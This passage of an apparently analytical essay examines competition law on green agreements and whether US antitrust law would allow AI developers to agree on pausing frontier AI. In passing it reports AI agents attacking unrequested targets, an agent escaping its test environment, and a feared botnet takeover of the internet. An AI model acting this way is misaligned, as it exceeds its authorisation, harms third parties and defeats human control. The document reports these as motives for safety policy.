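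- **Firms choose sustainability before output.** Schinkel and Spiegel cite an earlier model by Myles and Hashimzade in which firms choose prices and environmental spending at the same time. A cartel there raises prices and spends less.
- **Buyers will pay for at least some sustainability.** If they won't, a firm interested only in profit spends nothing on it, with or without an agreement. The fuel companies in the earlier example could not profit from what selfish drivers would gain by switching together, because no driver would pay more at the pump. Only firms with another motive, such as fear of regulation or lawsuits, would propose the switch.

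Dolmans disputes the assumptions about buyers and the assumption that firms care only about profit. Schinkel and Treuren tested the profit assumption in *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024), the published version of their study. They found that agreements on the level of responsibility reduce effort even when firms also care about responsibility for its own sake.

*Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) also provides some evidence from real firms. It compares the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry in 1998–2002 with those in 2008–2012, and uses surveys in 25 countries to measure how much people would sacrifice for the environment. When the environmental concern of a firm's customers rose by one standard deviation more than average, its clean patents grew about 16% more than its dirty ones. When competition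 also increased by one standard deviation more than average, the difference was 20%. Competition alone had no statistically significant effect after controlling for other influences.

They explain that competition encourages firms to develop cleaner cars if customers care about pollution, because a firm with a cleaner car escapes price competition. But competition also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them. When clean technology is expensive to develop, this second effect can outweigh the first, and pollution rises.

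The study is weaker evidence against green agreements than it may seem, because it did not examine any. Its model also conflicts with Schinkel and Spiegel's on price cartels. In the car model, a firm that fails to innovate still gets its share of the cartel's profit, so collusion on price makes innovation less attractive. The clean share of patents rose by 35 percentage points in these years. The researchers attributed about 20 of those points to fuel prices, which doubled, and most of the rest to environmental policy. Green values did not drive the rise, and changes in values and competition together slightly reduced the clean share. These findings favour taxes and rules over competition and agreements.

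### What could evidence settle?

Much of the dispute about firms' behaviour is factual. Economists can estimate from sales data how readily buyers switch between two brands. Dolmans and Schinkel disagree about how much a firm gains when its rivals become cleaner, which is harder to measure. Dolmans lists long-term survival among the gains. This is unconvincing for climate change, because one firm's share of the avoided damage is about as negligible as one buyer's. Shared reputation, lower costs when everyone buys the same new equipment, and protection from lawsuits are more promising.

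The lack of clear cases under the Dutch and UK exceptions fits Schinkel and Treuren's view that genuine agreements are rare, though fear of lawsuits by customers could also explain it.

The full compensation principle assumes that buyers have a right to the old, low price, which no study can establish or refute. The polluter pays principle assumes instead that neighbours have a right to clean air. This second view is more persuasive when the harm is serious and the neighbours never agreed to it, but it shows only that somebody should make buyers pay. Whether a competition authority may do so when parliament has not is a question about democracy, and it would remain even if every agreement worked as its supporters hoped.

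### Who should speak for future people?

Unlike a living neighbour, someone who will be born in 2090 can't vote for a stricter law or sue the factory, and she can't refuse to buy the product either. Galli and Santoni say the law must choose between today's consumers, who want more products at lower prices, and future consumers, who will live with the damage.

One reason to let competition authorities represent future people is that legislatures neglect them, as markets do. Politicians answer to people who vote now, so the neglect that makes prices too low also makes laws too weak. An independent authority does not face elections. Some damage is also permanent. A later parliament can end a cartel, but it can't bring back an extinct species. Dolmans wants authorities to accept clear climate benefits without dividing them up, because those benefits reach both current and future consumers.

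An authority that is independent of voters is still not accountable to future people. Firms have to prove the benefits themselves, so in practice those that stand to gain from higher prices would represent future people. If the benefit never arrived, the people it was meant for could not complain, and most of the officials who had accepted the forecast would be dead. Today's buyers at least notice when a promised saving doesn't appear on their bills. An authority could also justify almost any restraint whose benefits lie far enough ahead by choosing a low enough discount rate.

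Legislatures have given some weight to future people. The UK has a binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court relied partly on that duty when it made parliament revise the country's climate law. The complaints came from living people, however, and the court did not give rights to the unborn. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them.

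Elected politicians and the competition authority can also share the task. The Dutch draft of 2020 and the UK's climate exception both come close to this. Politicians decide how much to protect future people by setting a target or a value per tonne, so firms can't choose a convenient figure.

The arrangement fails where no target exists, as with a danger that legislators have only begun to discuss. An authority must then decide how to interpret the lack of a target. If parliament has debated a problem for decades and declined to act, the authority would be overruling it by approving a private agreement to address the problem. If the danger is new, parliament's inaction is more likely to be neglect, which gives the authority a better reason to act. It would still have no official figure for what the benefit is worth, and the first estimate would come from the firms that wanted the restraint.

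## Who would gain from an AI safety agreement, and how much?

An accident with a powerful AI system, or an attack planned with the help of one, could kill people who have never used AI. In 2026 the heads of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for progress in AI to slow down. Both companies worry that if one developer slows down alone, it will lose ground to less careful rivals, so they want others to join.

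### What have people proposed?

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most detailed plan in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. If a model failed, these steps would follow:

1. its developer stops further work on it;
2. other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models;
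3. researchers investigate the dangerous capability and add safeguards;
4. work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The plan has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, each hire the same auditor and pause when its tests trigger it, or be required by law to pause. Only the agreement and the shared auditor clearly raise the question of a restraint among competitors.

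In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). By June 2026 Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It thought pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

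Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

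Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian countries. The second step worries competition lawyers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or give them a narrow antitrust waiver.

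OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within a day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to give evaluators the same access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and four consumers soon sued both companies, Google and SpaceXAI over the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

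In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to developers that broke the rules.

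Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the piece that actually came next, average this over many pieces and reverse the sign. The result is the model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means a better model.

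Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure. If he is right, an agreement to limit perplexity might do customers little harm but would not make anyone much safer, because developers could comply while their models became more dangerous.

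### What would customers lose?

These proposals involve four types of agreement, with very different costs to customers.

| Agreement | What customers lose | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Very little, perhaps a small share of the cost | Mainly customers, who get safer products, and anyone whom a missed flaw would have harmed |
| Common safety standard | Higher prices, later releases, no choice of a less restricted model | Customers and the possible victims of misuse |
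| Delay | Better models for as long as it lasts | All five groups, if developers use the time to make AI safer |
| Halt | Every improvement until it ends | All five groups, possibly by more than under a delay |

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Felstead argued that year that joint tests catch dangers one company's own staff would miss. Customers give up almost nothing for this testing, so it hardly matters whether benefits to other people count too.

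A common standard can affect customers more than shared testing does, depending on what it requires. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, which would affect customers about as little as shared testing. A standard that required months of checks before each release, or made every model refuse certain requests, would affect them more. Some customers would gain too, because they want a model that does not leak their data or delete their files.

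Under a delay or a halt, customers keep the models they already have but go without better ones, which could be a large loss. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. If that rate continued, the length would double three times in a year, so a one-year delay could leave a customer with a model that handles one-hour tasks instead of one that handles eight-hour tasks.

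When a single company delays, its customers can switch to a competitor, but they would not have that option under an agreement that covered every leading developer. OpenAI said there was "a real competitive cost" when it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and gives people choice.

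The developers might even profit from a delay, if subscribers kept paying for the old models while the companies spent less on training new ones. An authority would then have the same reason to be suspicious as it had with the Dutch electricity producers, who would have kept their spare emission allowances.

### An invented delay

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all the leading developers agree to delay their next models by a year. Each of their 100 million subscribers loses benefits worth $240, the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month, for a total loss of $24 billion. In return, the delay cuts everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000.

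Economists put a price on such a cut with the value of a statistical life. They usually derive it from choices that people make about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million between them and one of them can be expected to die:

value of a statistical life = payment ÷ change in risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

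The $10 million value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for a little more safety, not what anyone would accept in exchange for their life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million in 2023, so $10 million is a fairly ordinary figure for an American calculation.

Each subscriber therefore gains $1,000 and loses $240. Together they gain $100 billion against a loss of $24 billion, so the delay more than compensates them even if nobody else counts. They break even when the cut in risk is worth exactly $240:

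$240 ÷ $10 million = 2.4 in 100,000

The rest of the world gains far more in total than subscribers do. If everyone's life has the same value, the same cut in risk for all 8.2 billion people is worth $8.2 trillion. But an authority could approve the agreement without counting other people's benefits. Those benefits would affect its decision only if the cut in risk were smaller, or if most of it went to people who do not subscribe.

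| Cut in risk of death | Subscribers' gain | Everyone's gain | Counting subscribers only | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 for all | $100 billion | $8.2 trillion | Passes | Passes |
| 1 in 100,000 for all | $10 billion | $820 billion | Fails | Passes |
| 1 in 10 million for all | $0.1 billion | $8.2 billion | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in 100,000 for subscribers, 1 in 10,000 for others | $10 billion | $8.1 trillion | Fails | Passes |

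If everyone counts, the agreement breaks even when it cuts risk by about 3 in 10 million. For risks shared equally, counting people other than consumers therefore changes the result only if the cut is between that figure and 2.4 in 100,000. The last row might describe an engineered disease that spreads mostly in countries with weak health systems, where fewer people pay for AI.

In the hypothetical climate agreement, by contrast, each buyer paid €20 for a climate benefit worth 5 cents. One household product causes a tiny part of global warming, so making it cleaner does little for any one person. But only a handful of developers build the most powerful AI models, so an agreement among them could remove a noticeable part of the danger.

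The comparison also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Suppose the delay were certain to prevent a botnet attack that would kill nobody but do $300 billion of damage, an average of about $37 per person worldwide. The world would gain more than twelve times what subscribers lost, but subscribers would be worse off unless the attack would have cost them over six times the average. Counting benefits to outsiders could therefore matter a great deal for the danger that Amodei described as 6 to 12 months away.

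### Do larger studies agree?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion about government spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what citizens alive today would pay for their own safety, already justifies spending much more than governments do to reduce the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI. For example, cutting the risk of death for 330 million Americans by 1 in 1,000 would be worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million per statistical life. This argument doesn't depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which is the main reason some philosophers give for preventing catastrophes.

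*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think that the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. At the usual values of a statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. In Jones's model, most plausible assumptions justify spending at least 1% of output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

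That is about $300 billion a year for the United States, compared with $24 billion for subscribers in the hypothetical delay. But Jones was studying spending on AI safety, which need not keep better models from anyone. Taxpayers would bear the cost of that spending, whereas AI users would bear the cost of a delay.

The method is also less reliable for large risks. The value of a statistical life is based on small risks, and multiplying it by a 10% risk of death gives $1 million, which most people don't have. This objection hardly applies to the example, because its risk of 1 in 10,000 is close to the risks that workers accept.

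### What could change the result?

The subscriber's gain depends heavily on the choice of $10 million as the value of a statistical life. British transport planners use roughly £2 million. At $2.5 million, her gain falls from $1,000 to $250, which only just covers her $240 loss.

The loss could also be much larger than the subscription price, because some people get far more out of the service than they pay. If a better model would have made a programmer who costs $100,000 a year 5% more productive, the delay costs her employer $5,000. Even if one subscription in fifty were like this, the total loss would rise only to about $34 billion, and the agreement would still pass. Subscribers as a group would be worse off only if their average loss exceeded $1,000. The $240 could instead be too high, because subscribers keep a working model throughout the delay.

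A delay may also cause deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying new treatments by a year caused extra deaths equal to 1% of that number, 600,000 more people would die, compared with the 820,000 deaths that the safer technology can be expected to prevent. The net reduction in risk would be about 2.7 in 100,000, barely above the point where subscribers break even. Jones found in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), that people should accept much more danger from AI if it also makes them live longer.

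The 1 in 10,000 is the hardest number to defend, because it can't be estimated by counting past cases, as the risk of death on building sites can. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Both figures are old, and neither measures how much a delay would help, but they suggest that a small reduction in risk would be enough. If the risk were 0.38%, subscribers would break even if a delay removed about one part in 160 of it.

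Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers build AI and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. That seems right, but it makes the calculation harder for an authority, since the benefit then depends on what the developers do with the extra year. Amodei, who knows the technology well and also sells it, thinks that an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could "greatly reduce the risk".

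A delay that only postponed the danger would be worth much less. Someone with 40 years left to live who faced the same 1 in 10,000 risk a year later would gain one year of life if the catastrophe happened. If each year of her life counts equally, that is worth a fortieth of the benefit of removing the risk, or $25, far less than the $240 she lost.

The result also depends on who takes part. According to Felstead, Anthropic warned that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Suppose the delay cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 if every important developer joins, but raises it by the same amount if one stays out and takes the lead. With probability p that all of them join, the expected cut is

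p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, in units of 1 in 10,000

Subscribers need at least 0.24 of these units, so p must be at least 62%. An agreement that covered only American developers might well fall short, since Chinese developers could carry on. This explains why Anthropic would want developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

### Does it matter if some people are never born?

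The climate examples involved people who will be born in any case, into a cooler or a hotter world. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later births. Whether those missing lives are a loss is an ethical question, and the answer can enormously change the size of a safety agreement's benefit.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. If only living people count, the second war is slightly worse than the first, because at today's population it would kill about 82 million more than the 8.1 billion killed by the first. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants.

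About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, 130 billion more people would be born over the next thousand years. If the hypothetical delay cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save 13 million of these future lives on average, worth $130 trillion at $10 million each. A cut of only about 2 in 100 million would justify subscribers' $24 billion loss. Discounting future wellbeing by 1% a year would reduce the 130 billion lives to the equivalent of about 13 billion, still more than the number of people alive today.

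Many philosophers reject this sum. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists has missed nothing. On their view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, and the calculation should count only that harm. Others reply that most of us would think it wrong to bring a child into a life of constant pain, even though the child would not otherwise exist. They argue that if a bad life counts against creating someone, a good life should count in favour. Neither side has persuaded the other, and an authority is not well placed to settle the matter.

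Applying the value of a statistical life to people who may never exist is also a methodological mistake, because the figure comes from what living people pay to reduce their own risk of death.

Counting these people would also make it very hard to reject any agreement. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 130 of the future lives on average, worth $1.3 billion. No test could detect such a small cut, so developers could defend a $1 billion price rise with a claim that nobody could check. Shulman and Thornley made a related objection to basing public policy on the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which citizens of a democracy would not accept.

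They suggested counting what living people would willingly pay to give humanity a long future, on top of what they would pay for their own safety. If each subscriber would give $50 for this, the benefit of the hypothetical delay would rise by $5 billion, and the cut in each subscriber's own risk needed to break even would fall from 2.4 to 1.9 in 100,000. That would help justify an agreement that almost compensated its customers, without letting the interests of unborn people outweigh everyone else's.

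## Could US law count a cut in catastrophic AI risk?

In the hypothetical delay, subscribers lose $24 billion, while the cut in risk is worth $8.2 trillion to everyone alive. Before comparing those amounts, a US court would ask whether the developers had agreed on anything, then whether courts condemn that kind of agreement without hearing a justification, and then whether antitrust law recognises the justification they offer.

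### Has anyone agreed to anything?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only joint conduct, so a developer that pauses alone runs no risk under it. Felstead finds that Alaga and Schuett's plan carries little legal risk if developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, none if a law requires them to pause, and a lot if they sign a pausing agreement. The version with a shared auditor is harder to judge. Each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but promises to pause when the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed, so one company's test result holds back another company's product. Courts can treat separate contracts like these as a single agreement if each company signed knowing that the others would too.

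Most disputes over whether competitors made an agreement involve evidence that falls short of a contract. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. Plaintiffs need facts that point to a joint decision.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement is the sort of fact that can point to an agreement, because a company that would stop whatever its rivals did would have no need for the condition. But a coordinated pause depends on that condition. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties for cheating, also prove an agreement.

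The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell the company's main rival how their price war could end. Valassis settled.

### Would a court hear a justification at all?

An agreement to stop developing or releasing models is, in form, a limit on output, and courts usually condemn naked output limits per se. In one of the nearest decided cases, from 2003, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati condemned per se a drug company's agreement to pay a rival to keep a cheaper version of the company's heart drug off the market. The Supreme Court has since required a fuller analysis when such deals settle a patent dispute, but AI developers would have no patent dispute to settle.

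The developers could argue that judges have too little experience of AI to condemn an agreement automatically, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1982. Doctors in Arizona had defended an agreement on maximum fees by saying that courts knew little about the health care industry, and the Court replied that the rule on price fixing was the same for every industry. Although judges may be new to AI, they have seen many agreements in which rivals promise to supply less.

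Defenders of an agreement to pause AI development could also cite the Supreme Court's decision not to apply the per se rule to college football broadcasts. The Court reasoned that teams must agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have any football to sell. But AI developers already sell models without having agreed to pause.

A quick look is a shorter version of the rule of reason that falls between the two main methods. A court uses it when anyone with a basic knowledge of economics could see that an agreement would harm customers. The plaintiffs then don't have to prove the harm in detail, and the defendants have to justify the agreement at once.

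An unconditional agreement to release nothing for a year would probably be illegal per se or fail a quick-look review. A pause that starts only when a model fails a published test, and ends when its developer has fixed the problem, has a better chance of being judged under the full rule of reason. Felstead thinks the argument for full review would be stronger if an independent auditor ran objective tests and had no discretion over the result.

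### Which safety benefits would count?

Getting to the rule of reason would not bring most of the $8.2 trillion into the calculation.

| How the court treats the pause | Benefits it would count in the invented delay |
|---|---|
| Condemns it per se | None |
| Hears a defence based on public safety | None |
| Hears a defence based on quality that buyers value | At most $100 billion, the subscribers' own gain |
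| Treats it as part of joint research or a standard | What the joint project does for customers |

The developers' most natural argument is that a pause prevents deaths, but the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in the engineers' case. Felstead suggests that judges might treat a monitored pause triggered by tests more favourably, because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and widespread, and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But an unsafe bridge also endangers many people who have no contract with the engineer. The scale is new, but Justice Stevens's reasoning did not depend on how many people might die.

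A judge who thought a catastrophe was likely might still look for a way around the precedent. The developers could argue that competition requires customers to be alive. This has some merit, but the Supreme Court rejected a milder, related argument in 1940, when oil companies claimed that they were only protecting their industry from ruinous competition.

Apple did better by presenting security as something its customers wanted, and the developers could try the same. This works for dangers such as leaked data or deleted files, because a developer can win business with a model that avoids them. Catastrophic risk is different because a subscriber's safety depends on every powerful model, including those she never uses, so moving to the most careful developer hardly changes her risk. She is like the selfish driver who wouldn't buy clean fuel alone but would gain if everyone switched. The developers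 might therefore find almost no evidence in their sales that customers value a pause, even if each customer gains $1,000 from it.

Apple's rules also made the iPhone more distinct from other phones, whereas a pause doesn't make any model better than its rivals. The plaintiffs would say that the developers, like the dentists who withheld x-rays, had decided for their customers what was good for them.

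If a court accepted the argument anyway, it would count only what subscribers gain. A pause that mostly protected other people could therefore fail even if they gained trillions of dollars from it. Some of those people are customers in other markets, such as bank customers whom a botnet would have locked out of their accounts. The case law on benefits in other markets is unsettled, but it would probably not help them, because it concerns gains from competition, such as lower prices or better products.

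The developers' best option is to make the restraint part of a larger, genuine joint project. A restraint is ancillary if it is subordinate to such a project and reasonably necessary for it, like the baker's promise in 1711 not to compete with the man who bought his bakery. Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models, and each promises not to release a model until the other has finished testing it. A wait of a few weeks is part of the test. A promise to stop all training for a year is much harder to defend as ancillary, because the tests could go ahead without it.

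A safety standard can work similarly if it tells buyers which models have passed. An agreement not to sell models that haven't passed goes further, and courts have reason to be wary. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, brought 230 new members to a fire safety association's meeting to stop the association from approving plastic conduit. They won the vote 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a verdict against the largest of them stand. The steel makers had raised a safety concern, that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, but they also stood to lose sales to plastic conduit.

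People who buy nothing from the developers could gain a lot from joint testing, because testers can catch harmful flaws before release. A court could uphold the testing without counting that gain, because the testing harms customers so little.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the four plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to the four services in the US. They claim that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

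Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, and Stan report the main events on which the plaintiffs rely:

- **July 2026.** Senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.
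- **12 September.** Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. On the same day Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals.
- **14 September.** Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- **15 September.** OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

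The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, but they argue that they don't need them because the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also say that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies understood they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

The inference from the waiver is weak, because cautious companies ask for legal protection for many things that turn out to be lawful. Lehane's remark could be more damaging if the companies spent several weeks discussing release dates, but shared testing would be easy to defend. The plaintiffs would see the companies' internal records only if the case survived an early motion to dismiss.

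Plaintiffs also have to identify what the companies agreed to do. Public support for going slower, with no date, amount or threshold, may be too vague to count as an agreement to limit output. To win damages, they must also show that they have already lost something, which means working out which models the companies would have released otherwise. Michigan had a similar difficulty when it blamed oil companies for energy technology that had never reached the market. OpenAI's halt to training in September is weak evidence for plaintiffs, because an escaped agent is a reason to stop regardless of what rivals do.

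If the plaintiffs overcame these obstacles, the damages could be large. For example, if 50 million subscribers had each lost service worth $10, they would total $500 million. The court would triple that to $1.5 billion, and any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it.

By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling in the case.

Stan noted that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. This may not weaken their case. Under the per se rule good motives make no difference, and under the rule of reason a public safety justification fails whether or not it is true. The defence lawyers lost even though the Supreme Court assumed that their boycott had helped poor defendants. By not disputing the danger, the plaintiffs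 also avoid an expensive fight between experts over how likely a catastrophe is.

The companies' sincerity might even help the plaintiffs, because a company that believes it is useless to slow down alone has a strong reason to seek an agreement. The judge in the Texas coal case used similar reasoning when he treated the asset managers' shared moral aim as evidence of a conspiracy. Sincerity would help the companies only if the court accepted safety as a form of quality. They would then have to show that the added safety was worth more to subscribers than the lost progress.

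According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They oppose the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Individual accountability works well for dangers that customers can notice and avoid by switching developers, but it does much less to protect people who never chose a developer.

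### How have officials and experts reacted?

Three days before the lawsuit, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion, did not directly name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

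Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation, and Fortune reported that he has called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". The companies meanwhile approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business jargon, is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers. The Justice Department is part of the same administration and can bring criminal as well as civil cases, so the companies could not safely assume that it would leave a slowdown unchallenged.

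These officials questioned the companies' motives more than the size of the danger. The antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled in November were more concerned with how the law should treat a slowdown. The Chamber asked them whether existing principles could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from naked restraints, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

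The expert who cited the engineers' case objected even to relying on existing principles. The expert argued that accepting harm to competition as far as safety required would invite agencies, and perhaps courts, to offset competitive harm with benefits unrelated to competition. In the expert's view, agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to do this, and counting safety could lead to counting other social and economic goals. The expert preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

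The same worry led the Dutch and European authorities to limit whose benefits they count. But guidance would not remove the problem. If the agencies promise to tolerate a pause that harms subscribers, they must think something outweighs the harm, most likely the safety of people who don't subscribe. If they consider only subscribers, the guidance adds little to what a court would do anyway.

### What are the ways round the problem?

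An antitrust agency could not by itself grant the waiver that Amodei wanted. It can promise not to sue, but it has no general power to take away other people's right to sue. There are six main ways to get more legal protection, and they differ in who would consider the interests of the people a pause protects.

| Route | Who decides | Would that person or body weigh benefits to non-buyers? |
|---|---|---|
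| Business review letter | Justice Department | Perhaps informally, when deciding whether to sue |
| New guidelines on collaboration | Justice Department and FTC | Only if they departed from their past approach |
| Research and production act | Courts | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President or a delegate, and the Attorney General | Yes, as part of national defence |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, when it writes the exemption |
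| Legal mandate | Congress or a regulator | Yes |

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may state whether it intends to challenge their plan, or decline to state its intentions. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department promised answers within seven days. In July 2020 it cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about their capacity for making antibody treatments. Those companies were trying to increase supply and promised not to discuss prices, whereas an AI pause would reduce supply. State attorneys general and customers could also sue despite a favourable letter.

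The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024 and have been considering a replacement since early 2026. According to Felstead, several people who responded to their public inquiry asked them to protect AI developers' safety work. Ferguson may be open to that, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

The old guidelines included safety zones for agreements that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of any affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could replace it. Neither would cover a pause, which is useful only if nearly all the leading developers join, leaving few or no independent rivals. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason, but courts could disagree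 with them and would still have to decide which safety benefits count.

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 for joint research, then extended it to joint production and to organisations that develop standards. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the antitrust agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that. Joint safety tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. An agreement to pause development would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products and most promises to stay out of other research.

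Felstead proposes amending the act to allow output limits that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Courts could then no longer condemn those limits per se. But the act requires courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and a lower risk of death for people who don't buy AI is not such a factor. Congress would have to change that wording too. Otherwise the developers would avoid the per se rule but still lose under the engineers' case.

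Under the act, courts must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. If Chinese developers stayed outside a pause, the American ones could argue that it did less harm to competition because customers still had alternatives. The pause would then be easier to defend in court, but it would do less for safety or even make things worse.

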